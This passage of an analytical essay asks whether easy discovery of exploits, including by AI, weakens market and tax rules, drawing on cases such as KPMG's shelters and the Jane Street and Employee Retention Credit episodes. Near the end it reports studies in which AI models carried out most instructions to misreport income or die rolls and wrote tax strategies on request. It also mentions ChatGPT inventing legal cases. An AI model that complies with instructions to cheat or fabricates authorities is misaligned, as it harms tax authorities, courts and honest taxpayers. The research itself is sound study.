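This speed bump caused a legal problem, because the order protection rule covers only quotes that traders can reach "immediately". Rival exchanges argued that IEX's quotes didn't qualify. Although the market was automated, the SEC still had to interpret the word in light of the rule's purpose, and it decided that a delay of less than a millisecond was too short to defeat that purpose. In 2020 the SEC rejected another exchange's plan for a delay of up to four milliseconds that would apply only to orders that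 trade against existing quotes.

Budish and colleagues propose a more thorough change, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. If one firm is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals, its lead matters only when news arrives in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which happens one time in 10,000. Otherwise several firms can react in time, so they have to compete by offering a better price.

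The main American exchanges haven't adopted these auctions for ordinary trading. The exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, and the firms that win races also have a reason to oppose the change. The rule remains unrepaired even though a repair is known, as happened with the tax errors that Congress left uncorrected.

### Arbitrage or manipulation?

Regulators can also use broad bans on manipulation, which don't require them to predict each exploit. In spoofing, for example, a trader places a large order that they don't intend to fill. Other traders' software treats the order as real demand and moves the price. The spoofer then trades in the opposite direction and cancels the large order. Exchanges let everyone cancel orders, so each step looks ordinary. Congress banned spoofing in 2010 and defined it by the trader's intent to cancel. Michael Coscia, the first trader convicted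 under the ban, argued that it was too vague, but an appeals court rejected that argument in 2017. The NASD had lost a similar dispute when it tried to define a professional by counting trades.

Intent is hard to prove, though, as the Indian case against Jane Street shows. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, barred the American trading firm from Indian markets and ordered it to hand over about $567 million in allegedly unlawful gains. SEBI lifted the ban later that month, after Jane Street put the money in escrow.

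SEBI's main example is January 17, 2024. SEBI says Jane Street bought large amounts of Indian bank shares and futures in the morning, which pushed up the Bank Nifty index. Meanwhile, the firm built a much larger position in options that would pay if the index fell. It then sold the shares and futures, and the index dropped. By SEBI's figures, Jane Street lost about $7 million on the shares and futures and made about $88 million on the options.

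Jane Street says this was ordinary arbitrage, closing a gap between the index's price in the options market and the price of its underlying shares. It told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that surveillance reports by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had found no manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*).

The relative size of the two positions is probably SEBI's best evidence. In simple arbitrage they should roughly offset each other, but SEBI says the options position was more than seven times as large. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a firm can have other reasons to hold options, and any large purchase of shares tends to raise their price.

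The tribunal hasn't reached that question. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that Jane Street asked for more trading records to prepare its defence, and that SEBI called the amount "absurd". On October 21, 2026, more than a year after the ban, the tribunal put off its decision on the records, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

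### Why was the damage limited?

Automated search didn't destroy the rules in any of these cases, mainly because a price gap, unlike a tax exploit, disappears once someone trades on it. The first firm to reach a stale quote takes the £2 and the others get nothing. Dealers can also protect themselves by widening their spreads or withdrawing their quotes within a fraction of a second, and a tax authority has no equivalent defence.

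Market rules hold up much worse when traders profit from payments that the rules themselves require. From 2010 to 2012, JPMorgan's energy traders offered electricity in California at prices so low that the grid operator scheduled their power plants to run. The bank then collected payments that were supposed to cover the plants' costs, at rates well above the market price. Using the exploit did not reduce the next payment. JPMorgan paid $410 million in 2013 to settle federal charges of market manipulation, without admitting or denying that it had broken the rules.

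Most of the automated search in stock markets also looked for chances to use a known exploit. Traders understood stale quotes by 1990, and the software only had to find the next one. The evidence on stale quotes therefore does little to show how many undiscovered loopholes a rulebook contains. Traders do sometimes discover new gaps. In 2013 the Wall Street Journal reported that fast firms on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange were learning of their own trades slightly before the public did, and using this to trade ahead of everyone else. In 2018 it reported that the loophole was back.

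Market rules are also unusually easy to search for gaps. Computers can read and apply the rules, a trader learns within milliseconds whether an idea works, and a successful idea makes money. Most statutes lack these features, so AI should find fewer exploits in them that people can use with confidence. But each of those exploits could do more damage, because thousands of people can use it before anyone closes the gap.

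## Do professional advisers restrain exploitation or spread it?

A trader whose software finds a stale quote can use it without asking anyone, but most large tax exploits need help from other people, such as a lawyer to write an opinion, a bank to lend money and an accountant to sign the return. If these people refuse often enough, they protect the rules even when exploits are easy to find. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Advisers seem to hold clients to clear rules but help them exploit vague ones. In the largest American tax shelter case, the advisers designed the scheme themselves.

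### Why would an adviser refuse?

A gatekeeper is someone who can block an exploit by refusing to cooperate. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they might be able to prevent, even though they aren't the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are one example.

A licensed adviser may refuse a plan that the client would accept, because the adviser gets only a small share of the gain and could lose a career. Suppose an accountant would earn $50,000 from one client's tax shelter but could lose a practice worth $3 million. The accountant should refuse if the chance of losing the practice is above one in 60. The client, who might save $4 million and risks only a penalty, would take much worse odds.

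The calculation changes if the accountant can sell the same shelter many times. With 186 clients, as KPMG had for BLIPS, the fees would come to $9.3 million, and one investigation would probably cover all the sales. Selling the shelter would then be profitable even if the accountant were certain to lose the practice.

An adviser's refusal also does little good if the client can hire someone else. Gilson (1990), writing about lawyers and strategic lawsuits, asks whether lawyers will want to be gatekeepers and whether clients will let them.

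### The rules for American tax advisers

Treasury regulations known as Circular 230 govern people who represent taxpayers before the IRS, including attorneys, certified public accountants and appraisers (Larry's Tax Law, *The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility Weighs In on the Proper Use*). Someone who breaks the rules can lose the right to do this work. The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility's *Drawing the Line* (2026) distinguishes such practice from preparing returns. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the IRS couldn't use its power over practitioners to license people who only prepare returns. As a result, many preparers have no licence that can be revoked.

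Circular 230 also bars practitioners from considering, in written advice, the chance that the IRS won't audit the return. Suppose a plan has a 20% chance of winning in court and the IRS challenges one user in ten. A user then has a 92% chance of keeping the tax benefit, but the practitioner must base the opinion on the 20%.

Advisers use standard phrases to express a plan's chance of winning. Only "more likely than not" has an official number, and the percentages attached to the other phrases are rough conventions.

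| Phrase | Chance of winning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | About 20% | Usually no penalty for the client if the return discloses the position |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | Usually no penalty, even without disclosure |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | A preparer can generally sign a return that uses a tax shelter without risking a penalty |
| Should | About 70% or more | Extra reassurance for clients and lenders |
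| Will | About 90% or more | The strongest reassurance |

A preparer who takes an unreasonable position on a tax return can owe a penalty of half the fee, or three-quarters if the conduct was reckless or deliberate. Anyone who uses a transaction the IRS lists as abusive has to disclose it, and so do their main advisers, who also have to keep a list of the clients they advised.

Many people rely on advisers whom these rules barely reach. More than half of individual taxpayers used a paid preparer in the 2024 fiscal year, according to TheTaxBook's *GAO Report on Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026). The Tax Adviser's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions review shows* describes a test in six states in which people posing as low-income clients visited preparers without professional credentials, some of whom made up deductions. The penalties for such preparers are weak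 in practice. By January 2025, the IRS had collected only 18.85% of the penalties it had imposed on them for the 2018 to 2021 tax years, according to Thomson Reuters' *New report fuels calls to regulate uncredentialed tax preparers*.

### What do audited returns show?

*Expert Intermediaries and Legal Compliance* (Klepper, Mazur and Nagin, 1991) used IRS figures on how much tax people underpaid on each line of the return. According to *Tax Compliance* (Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein), the results suggest that preparers increased compliance on clear items such as wages and reduced it on ambiguous ones such as employees' business expenses. An index of ambiguity based on the IRS's published rulings gives a similar pattern. Preparers can also pass the tax authority's warnings on to their clients, as they seem to have done when Pennsylvania cracked down on people who hadn't paid estimated tax.

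These figures count a position as noncompliance whenever the IRS examiner disagreed with it, even if a court might have accepted it. So some of the extra noncompliance on ambiguous lines was probably legal avoidance.

Klepper and colleagues didn't account for people choosing whether to hire an adviser. *Tax Return Preparers and Tax Evasion* (Dubin, Kalsow and Udell, 1998) shows how much this could matter, using about 50,000 random audits of 1979 returns. It counts CPAs, attorneys and public accountants as "practitioners".

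| Who prepared the return | Share of returns | Share of underpaid tax | Average underpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxpayer | 44.2% | 22.8% | $112 |
| An unpaid helper | 10.6% | 3.7% | $130 |
| Another paid preparer | 28.5% | 30.8% | $225 |
| A practitioner | 16.7% | 42.7% | $655 |

Clients of tax practitioners underpaid by almost six times as much as people who prepared their own returns. But they had about 7.5 times as much income from sources such as businesses, investments, rents and farms, which is much easier to misreport than wages. Relative to that income, they underpaid slightly less.

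Researchers who tried to correct for these differences reached opposite conclusions from the same year's audits. Erard (1993) analysed about 14,000 individual returns and found that using a lawyer or CPA was associated with more noncompliance. Dubin and colleagues used averages for the IRS's 58 districts and found that practitioners reduced it. Individual returns are usually better evidence than averages, but Erard grouped unpaid helpers with people who prepared their own returns, a grouping that Dubin and colleagues think can mislead. The overall effect is unsettled. It may matter less than how the effect differs between clear and ambiguous items, because an adviser who prevents mistakes about wages can still help a client exploit a loophole.

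Newer evidence from Italy suggests that clients look for advisers who suit them. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Tax Professionals and Tax Evasion*, studied every sole proprietor in the country over seven tax years. A taxpayer's evasion was correlated with that of the same adviser's other clients, partly because taxpayers sorted themselves between stricter and laxer advisers. If an honest adviser refuses, the client may simply go to a laxer one.

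### How the gatekeepers failed at KPMG

In August 2005 KPMG admitted to a fraud that had generated at least $11 billion in false tax losses, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). According to court papers, the lost tax was at least $2.5 billion. The case covered four tax shelters called FLIP, OPIS, BLIPS and SOS.

KPMG admitted that its opinion letters, which should have stopped the shelters, falsely described the transactions as legitimate investments when the clients wanted a tax loss. Law firms also supplied supposedly independent opinions, but prosecutors alleged that people involved in designing and selling the shelters had prepared them. According to the charges, some of KPMG's own tax experts warned that the shelters were close to frivolous, and the firm's leaders went ahead anyway.

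KPMG had earlier told Senate investigators that it gave clients a "more likely than not" opinion on every strategy under review. Such an opinion offers little protection when the adviser who writes it earns a percentage of the tax loss.

Competition made it harder for advisers to refuse. The 1998 memo that weighed KPMG's fees against the penalty for not registering OPIS, reproduced in Frontline's *Tax Me If You Can*, also argued that none of KPMG's competitors registered the tax products they sold to individuals, so KPMG wouldn't be able to compete if it did. It also said the IRS lacked the resources to enforce the registration rule.

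KPMG's $456 million settlement consisted of $128 million in fees from the shelters, $100 million for failing to register them, and $228 million for tax the IRS could no longer collect because the firm had delayed handing over documents. The total was about 3.6 times the fees, so, ignoring costs and reputation, selling the shelters would have looked profitable to anyone who put the chance of such a settlement below 28%.

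The threat to KPMG's licence was weaker still. Prosecutors deferred the criminal charge and dropped it after KPMG complied with their agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had collapsed in 2002 after a criminal case, leaving four firms to audit most of America's largest companies, and few people wanted to lose another. Accountancy Age's *KPMG US to pay hefty fines* reports that Texas regulators fined KPMG the maximum of $1,000 for each of 96 violations but didn't enforce the suspension of its licence.

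Many of the individual prosecutions failed too. A judge dismissed the charges against 13 defendants because the government had pressed KPMG to stop paying their legal fees, as the law firm Wood LLP recounts. A jury convicted three others in 2008, including Raymond Ruble, a lawyer who had written opinions for the shelters. Smaller firms were easier to punish. Jenkens & Gilchrist, a Texas law firm that wrote opinions for similar shelters, agreed to pay $76 million in 2007 and closed.

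The settlement required KPMG to close its tax practice for wealthy individuals and stop selling ready-made tax products. Congress had already raised the penalties in 2004. If the IRS has listed a shelter, an adviser who deliberately fails to disclose it now owes 75% of the fees. On the memo's average OPIS fee of $360,000, the penalty would be $270,000 instead of at most $31,000. Since 2010, a legal opinion has not protected clients from penalties if a court finds that a transaction lacks economic substance.

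These changes didn't end the business. In 2023 a jury convicted two promoters who had sold $1.3 billion in false deductions for donating development rights over land. They too had needed accountants and appraisers, and had found some willing to help.

### What if the idea comes from a machine?

A client who gets an exploit from an AI system may never show it to an adviser who could object, though some clients still do. In the opinion article *AI is creating a new class of tax liability*, Farris (2026) describes accountants having to dismantle "AI-generated fiction" before it leads to an audit.

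In mid-2026 the IRS issued guidance for tax professionals who use AI. It leaves their duties of competence, due diligence and confidentiality unchanged, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*. Syracuse Law Review's *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI?* (2026) adds that practitioners remain responsible for the accuracy of work they prepare with AI. Courts had already taken this view of lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. These rules do not restrain taxpayers who use AI without a professional.

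The disclosure rules have a similar gap for inexpensive advice on abusive transactions. When the clients are individuals, an adviser generally has to report a listed transaction only after earning at least $10,000 from it. A $20-a-month AI subscription costs far less. The taxpayer still has to disclose the transaction, but the IRS doesn't get an adviser's report or the client list that could lead it to other users. The IRS may sometimes be able to obtain the AI conversation instead. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude.

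AI companies could act as gatekeepers themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI's usage policies prohibited tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional was involved. But the models in the Shelter Check study wrote tax strategies on request, and the untrained SocioHack model almost never refused when the prompt asked only for a high score. A large AI company has more reputation to lose than an accountant, but users it refuses can run a free model on their own computers.

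According to Swider, it is not known how willing people who prepare their own tax returns are to rely on AI advice. In laboratory experiments reported in *Behavioral Factors in Tax Preparer and Tax Compliance Choices* (Alm, Yan and colleagues, 2026), participants preferred preparers with credentials even when the credentials made no difference to the outcome. People may also understand the same advice differently when a machine gives it. Cauble (2026) surveyed 2,191 American adults and found that, in many cases, their impression of IRS guidance depended on whether it came from an automated tool or a publication.

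Other gates remain even if the client has no tax adviser:

- The taxpayer has to sign the return under penalty of perjury. This discourages lies, but it does less to discourage a plan that the taxpayer believes is legal.
- A shelter like BLIPS needs a bank to lend tens of millions of dollars. Banks can refuse, though Deutsche Bank paid about $554 million in 2010 over its part in such shelters.
- American accounting rules let a company include a tax saving in its reported profits only if the saving would more likely than not survive an examination by a fully informed tax authority. Auditors check this, so a plan with a 40% chance does nothing for reported profits at first.
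- Company and land registries mostly check whether forms are complete, so they rarely stop an exploit.

A household that only has to fill in one more line on its tax return faces just the first of these. Replacing advisers with AI should therefore weaken rules more where an exploit needs no loan, company or auditor.

### Are gatekeepers part of the search cost?

An adviser who knows about an exploit but doesn't mention it protects the rule only until the client hears about the exploit elsewhere. This protection depends on the exploit being hard for the client to find, so AI could remove it. Refusing to sign the return doesn't depend on that, because it protects the rule even after the client has found the exploit.

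Advisers probably add little protection of their own against exploits. Klepper and colleagues' results suggest that advisers are least strict where the law is ambiguous, which is where many exploits are found, and the Italian results suggest that a client refused by one adviser can find a more accommodating one. Banks and auditors are a more independent obstacle, but mainly for large transactions.

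Tax returns could show whether preparers restrain clients by refusing to claim aggressive deductions or mainly by not mentioning them. Suppose AI makes an aggressive but arguable deduction widely known. If preparers had mainly kept quiet about it, claims should rise on professionally prepared returns too, because clients will ask for the deduction and get it. If preparers refuse to claim it, the rise should be concentrated among people who file their own returns, including some who recently left a preparer.

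## What restrains people who already know of an exploit?

A taxpayer who knows of an exploit, and has an adviser or an AI system willing to help, can still decide not to use it. If most such taxpayers hold back, rules don't depend much on exploits being hard to find. Large companies turn down many tax plans, mostly because they expect to lose in court or worry about their reputation. Conscience seems to restrain a minority of individuals, though most of the evidence comes from people who lied or didn't pay, not people who used a legal exploit.

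### What can a court do?

Judges often read a tax statute in light of its purpose. Zelenak (2023) endorses this approach in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Tax Shelters*. American courts can also disregard a transaction that lacks economic substance, which is how Liberty Global lost its refund. Congress wrote this test into the tax code in 2010. Where the test applies, the transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

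The computer maker Compaq's case shows how hard the test can be to apply. In September 1992 an investment firm brought Compaq a plan involving shares in Royal Dutch Petroleum, which was about to pay a dividend. Compaq bought about $888 million of the shares and sold them about an hour later, on terms that let it keep the dividend:

- The dividend was $22.55 million.
- The Dutch government withheld $3.38 million of it in tax.
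- The shares were worth less without the dividend, so Compaq lost $20.65 million on the trade, including commissions.

Compaq was therefore about $1.5 million worse off, unless it could claim an American tax credit for the $3.38 million.

In 1999 the Tax Court ruled that the trade had no economic substance and added a 20% penalty. It counted the Dutch tax as a cost of the trade, which meant that Compaq had lost money and could only have wanted the credit. A federal appeals court reversed this in 2001. It didn't count the tax as a cost, so it found that Compaq had made a profit of $1.9 million before tax. By then Congress had closed the loophole by requiring companies to hold shares for at least 16 days to get the credit.

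Nobody in 1992 could have known how the case would end, even with a faster search of the tax code. The doctrine restrains people partly because its results are uncertain.

Weisbach (2001), in *The Failure of Disclosure as an Approach to Shelters*, doubts that judges will reliably stop tax shelters, arguing that courts often read tax law literally and that for every decision against a shelter, another allows something similar. In several of the article's examples, the taxpayer won and Congress had to change the law. The article predates the 2010 statute, but the statute mostly restated a test that courts already used.

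Penalties deter people less than one might expect. Suppose a plan costs nothing to carry out, and a user who loses must pay the tax plus a 20% penalty. Even if the tax authority challenges every user, the plan is worth trying when it has more than a one-in-six chance of winning. A 40% penalty, which applies to undisclosed transactions without economic substance, raises that threshold to two in seven. If the authority examines only one user in ten, the penalty would have to exceed nine times the tax to deter people from a plan that always loses in court.

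Weisbach doubts that large public companies rely on escaping notice in this way. They file a form that reconciles the profits they report to shareholders with their taxable income, and a large shelter would usually show up there. Individuals and private companies have a better chance of going unnoticed.

### Who pays a tax that nobody enforces?

To measure how far conscience restrains people, researchers need a tax with no enforcement, such as the local tax that the Protestant church in Bavaria charged its members. Members legally owed between €5 and €100 a year, depending on their income. The church asked them by letter to work out the amount and pay it, but it didn't check their incomes or punish anyone who paid too little.

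In *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance*, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) compared church members' payments with what government tax records showed they owed. About 20% paid the full amount or more. Some of them were donating, since the church encouraged members to overpay, but Dwenger and colleagues think a sense of duty may explain a significant part of the compliance.

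The researchers then sent some members letters that threatened audits. The threats increased payments and didn't make people who had been paying willingly less willing. This matters for law because some economists worry that penalties lead people to see a duty as something they can pay to avoid. If that happened often, governments that toughened their penalties in response to AI could lose some existing voluntary compliance.

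The 20% figure is hard to apply to other taxes. People who dislike paying the church can leave it, so the remaining members are probably more willing to pay than the average taxpayer. But the sums were small and the church did nothing to collect them, so some members may have thrown the letter away without thinking of themselves as cheats.

In Bavaria, members who did nothing paid no tax, so inertia increased noncompliance. But with most tax exploits, a person who does nothing pays the full tax and paying less takes effort, so inertia protects most tax rules. An AI agent that fills in the return could remove that protection even if taxpayers' moral attitudes stayed the same.

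### What do Danish audits show?

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 people. The authority picked half of them at random for thorough audits and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters to random members of both groups, warning some that an audit was certain and others that they had a 50% chance of one.

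Employers, banks and other third parties report about 95% of Danish income directly to the tax authority. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts the evasion rate at 0.3% for this income and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports, so people evade tax on about 2% of all income.

NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of the study, attributes the country's low overall evasion rate more to third-party reporting than to any moral reluctance to cheat. If conscience explained the low rate, people should be nearly as honest about income that nobody else reports, and they are not. The comparison is imperfect because people with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from employees in other ways. But the experiment supports the same view, since people declared more after an audit, and warning letters had a larger effect when they gave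 a higher chance of one.

These results concern evasion. Third-party reporting gives much less protection against exploits, because the tax authority can know all the facts and still face a dispute about the law. An employer's report stops a worker from lying about a $60,000 salary, but not from declaring the full $60,000 and then claiming a deduction that Congress never meant to allow.

If people hide 37% of the income they could hide, when hiding it is a crime, they are unlikely to be more scrupulous about a plan that is arguably legal. But their honesty about the rest probably doesn't show that they would refuse such a plan. Kleven and colleagues also found that higher tax rates had only a small effect on evasion compared with their effect on legal avoidance and other behaviour, so people who refuse to lie may still be willing to rearrange their affairs to reduce their tax.

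### Why do companies turn plans down?

The best evidence on avoidance itself comes from a survey of corporate tax executives. For *Incentives for Tax Planning and Avoidance*, Graham, Hanlon and colleagues (2014) invited 2,806 companies to take part in 2007 and analysed answers from 595. The average company had $8.8 billion in assets. So that executives would not have to confess to anything, the researchers asked whether the company had ever considered and rejected a plan proposed by an outside firm. Of the 509 that answered, 395 (78%) said yes.

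The survey then asked those companies what had been important in the decision:

| Reason for turning the plan down | Rated important or very important |
|---|---|
| It lacked business purpose or economic substance | 86.1% |
| It could harm the company's reputation | 69.5% |
| The IRS might detect and challenge it | 62.1% |
| The media might cover it unfavourably | 57.6% |

Someone had already found these plans and explained them to the company, so the difficulty of finding them can't explain the refusals. This is strong evidence against the idea that rules work only because exploits are hard to find, at least for large companies.

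It doesn't show how often companies refuse. A company that rejected one plan and bought ten others would count among the 395. Some of the rejected plans were probably poor, and a better search might have found one that the company's lawyers could approve. Executives may also prefer to say that a plan lacked substance rather than that it cost too much.

Companies that rated reputation as important paid a higher share of their profits in tax over three years. They also scored lower on a common estimate of how likely a company is to use tax shelters, although that estimate can't be very accurate, because it gave the average public company in the survey a 94% chance of using one. Larger and more profitable companies worried more about their reputations, as did retailers, which depend on consumers' goodwill.

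It is less clear that the public punishes companies. In *Corporate Tax Shaming*, Hanlon, Hoopes and Shackelford (2025) reviewed the research and concluded that companies often fear damage to their reputation and adjust their behaviour, but found no strong evidence that customers, employees or investors respond meaningfully. *The Incidence, Valuation, and Management of Tax-Related Reputational Costs* found reputational costs during a wave of protests in 2011, and suggests that they occur only when public scrutiny is unusually high.

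Graham and colleagues point out that the companies with the most to lose from being caught using a tax shelter may never use one. Studies of companies that were caught would then mostly cover those with little to fear. Executives could therefore be right to worry even though researchers can't find the damage.

If the fear of losing customers is exaggerated, it may not last. A retailer with this fear might change its mind after watching five competitors use the same exploit and keep their customers. That would be more likely if exploits were easier to find, because more companies would find each one at about the same time.

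### The undersheltering puzzle

Desai and Dharmapala (2004), in *Corporate Tax Avoidance and High Powered Incentives*, credit Weisbach with naming the "undersheltering puzzle", the question of why companies don't use tax shelters more when they are easy to use and cost so little on average. Weisbach, who set out a wider argument in *Ten truths about tax shelters* (2002), has even wondered why any business pays tax at all. The puzzle suggests that companies passed up tax savings even when promoters telephoned to offer them.

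Desai and Dharmapala's own explanation is that a complicated structure that hides income from the tax authority can also help a dishonest manager hide it from shareholders, so shareholders may prefer the company to pay more tax and keep simpler books. They tested this on 658 companies between 1993 and 2002. Sheltering tended to fall when managers received more of their pay in shares and options, which gives them less reason to take money from the company. It didn't tend to fall in well-governed companies, where managers already had less opportunity to steal.

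The test depends on an indirect measure of tax sheltering. Desai and Dharmapala took the gap between a company's reported profits and its estimated taxable income, subtracted the part that accounting adjustments could explain, and counted the rest as sheltering. The rest would include any ordinary tax break they hadn't accounted for.

Charles McClure, an accounting professor, argues more simply that avoidance costs too much. According to Chicago Booth's *Businesses, Want to Pay Less Tax?*, McClure modelled the choices of 2,583 companies between 2007 and 2016 and estimated that costs other than tax reduced their pre-tax earnings by an average of 7.4%, or $65 million. An accounting rule that delays the reporting of uncertain tax savings also led the average company to pay $27.3 million more. That rule took effect in late 2006, so it can't explain why companies held back when Weisbach raised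 the question.

A model like McClure's estimates the costs of avoidance partly from how much tax companies avoid. If a company paid more tax because it had never heard of an exploit, the model could count that ignorance as a cost of avoidance. The $65 million may therefore include some search cost.

Some companies may pass up tax shelters because other investments earn more. The University of Iowa describes a study which found that companies with broader investment strategies put less into shelters for this reason. Companies with unpredictable futures also used fewer shelters, since a tax deduction is worth little in a year without profits.

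None of these theories explains much of the variation in tax avoidance between companies. *Explaining Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Belnap, Kroeger and Thornock, 2024) compared the main explanations from thirty years of research and found that even together they accounted for very little of it. Theories about dishonest managers and financial reporting did especially badly. *What Makes Companies Dodge Taxes?*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that investment opportunities explained 34% of the differences in companies' cash tax rates. Given the study's overall conclusion, this is probably 34% of the small part that the theories could explain.

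Individual managers mattered more, accounting for 24% of the variation, and their effect followed them from one company to the next. A manager who brings low tax rates to every employer might be less scrupulous than others, or might just know more exploits. AI could help separate these explanations. Once all managers can search equally well, the gaps between their companies should shrink if managers differ mainly in what they know, but remain if they differ in what they are willing to do.

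### Does conscience work through a machine?

Everyone in these studies personally had to choose whether to pay, lie or approve a plan. Someone who tells an AI agent to "get my tax bill as low as possible" makes a vaguer choice and may never learn what the agent did.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments on how people behave when they delegate. In the simplest, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six every time would pay 60 cents, compared with 35 for honest reports. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program in one of three ways.

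| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues think delegation makes cheating easier when people don't have to spell out the dishonest request.

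The table probably exaggerates the effect of the dial. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest. Choosing at random would have produced an honesty rate of one in seven, or 14%, which is almost exactly the observed rate. People who chose a middle setting may have wanted a compromise and not thought of it as lying. The main findings held when the researchers used the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the categories don't account for the whole effect.

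Köbis and colleagues also designed a task that resembled a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to report their income. They owed 35% of whatever they reported, and this tax went to the Red Cross. Participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model.

Participants asked for only slightly more cheating from the machine. On average, they wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for the human. The agents differed much more in how often they complied. Across the tax and die-roll tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

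The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may refuse more often. Warnings reduced the cheating. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked better than a general reminder about honesty, but a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add such a ban.

The tax task repeated the die-roll result in a more realistic setting, but the same team ran both experiments. Other researchers' experiments with different games had less worrying results. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people treated others about as generously when someone had chosen to delegate a decision to an AI model as when the model had taken over at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* used a game where a group must save enough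 together to avoid a shared loss, and found more cooperation when people delegated. Neither experiment tested whether people would misreport their income.

### What would survive delegation to an AI agent?

Köbis and colleagues studied lying, but a legal exploit doesn't require a lie, so the difference between human and machine agents is probably smaller for exploits. Audit evidence on tax preparers suggests that human advisers already help clients with ambiguous claims, so using a machine instead would eliminate fewer refusals. But the dial experiment may understate how easily people would delegate avoidance. Its participants could guess that "maximize profit" meant false reports, whereas a taxpayer who asks for the lowest legal bill has done nothing that feels wrong.

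The penalties would still apply, because they fall on the person who signs the return, no matter who chose the plan. Concern for reputation would still restrain a retailer whose tax affairs might reach the newspapers, though it has little effect on a household whose return nobody else sees. Conscience is the most vulnerable of the three, because people can't object to a plan they don't know about.

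An AI agent could be more scrupulous than its user. Its developer could set it to avoid plans that defeat the purpose of a rule unless the user asks for them, and most people rarely change default settings. One company's choice of default could therefore increase or reduce the use of exploits across millions of tax returns. Competition might push developers to build agents that seek the lowest tax bill, just as it pushed KPMG's partners to sell what their rivals were selling.

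An experiment with real tax software could measure how much conscience restrains people. The software would find the same arguable deduction for everyone. Half the users, chosen at random, would be told that Congress probably didn't intend the deduction and then decide whether to claim it. The other half would see only the final bill, with the deduction included, and a button to approve the return. If both groups claimed the deduction equally often, conscience had never protected the rule. If far fewer people in the first group claimed it, AI agents could weaken rules just by making such decisions for people.

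## What happened when Employee Retention Credit claims were mass-marketed?

The Employee Retention Credit was a pandemic tax credit for American employers that kept paying their staff. Congress's forecasters expected it to cost about $55 billion, but by June 2025 it had cost about $283 billion, partly because promoters persuaded large numbers of employers to claim it. The IRS couldn't check the claims fast enough, so it paid some false ones and kept many honest employers waiting for more than a year. This is good evidence that easy claiming can overwhelm a tax authority, but weaker evidence about loopholes, because many of the claims were probably just false.

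### Who qualified?

Congress created the credit in March 2020. For that year it was worth half of an employee's wages, up to $5,000 per person. An employer could qualify in either of two ways:

- A government order related to COVID-19 fully or partly suspended its business.
- Its gross receipts, roughly its sales, fell by more than half compared with the same quarter of 2019.

Congress later made the credit much more generous. For 2021, a fall of more than 20% was enough to qualify, and the maximum rose to $7,000 per employee per quarter. Over both years an employer could get up to $26,000 per employee, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra. In December 2020 Congress also opened the credit to employers that had taken forgivable loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, another relief scheme, and backdated the change. Employers could therefore amend their tax returns to claim for quarters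 that had already ended. They had until April 2024 to claim for 2020 and until April 2025 for 2021.

The IRS couldn't tell from a return whether an employer qualified. According to GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2026), employers reported the total wages they were claiming for, but not which test they had met. The gross receipts test used quarterly figures, but most employers reported their receipts only once a year, on a different return. Claims based on government orders were even harder to check. States, counties and cities all issued their own orders, courts struck some of them down, and nobody kept a central list. The law also didn't define "suspended" or "order".

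### How did the claims get out of hand?

In April 2020, the Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, expected the credit to cost $54.6 billion (Tax Notes, *JCT Releases Corrected CARES Act Revenue Estimates*, 2020). Congress later expanded the credit, so improper claims explain only part of the overrun.

The IRS processed fewer than 80,000 claims in the last three quarters of 2020, but more than 1.6 million in 2022. About 86% of all claims came on amended returns, which employers could file only on paper until mid-2024, so IRS staff had to process them by hand.

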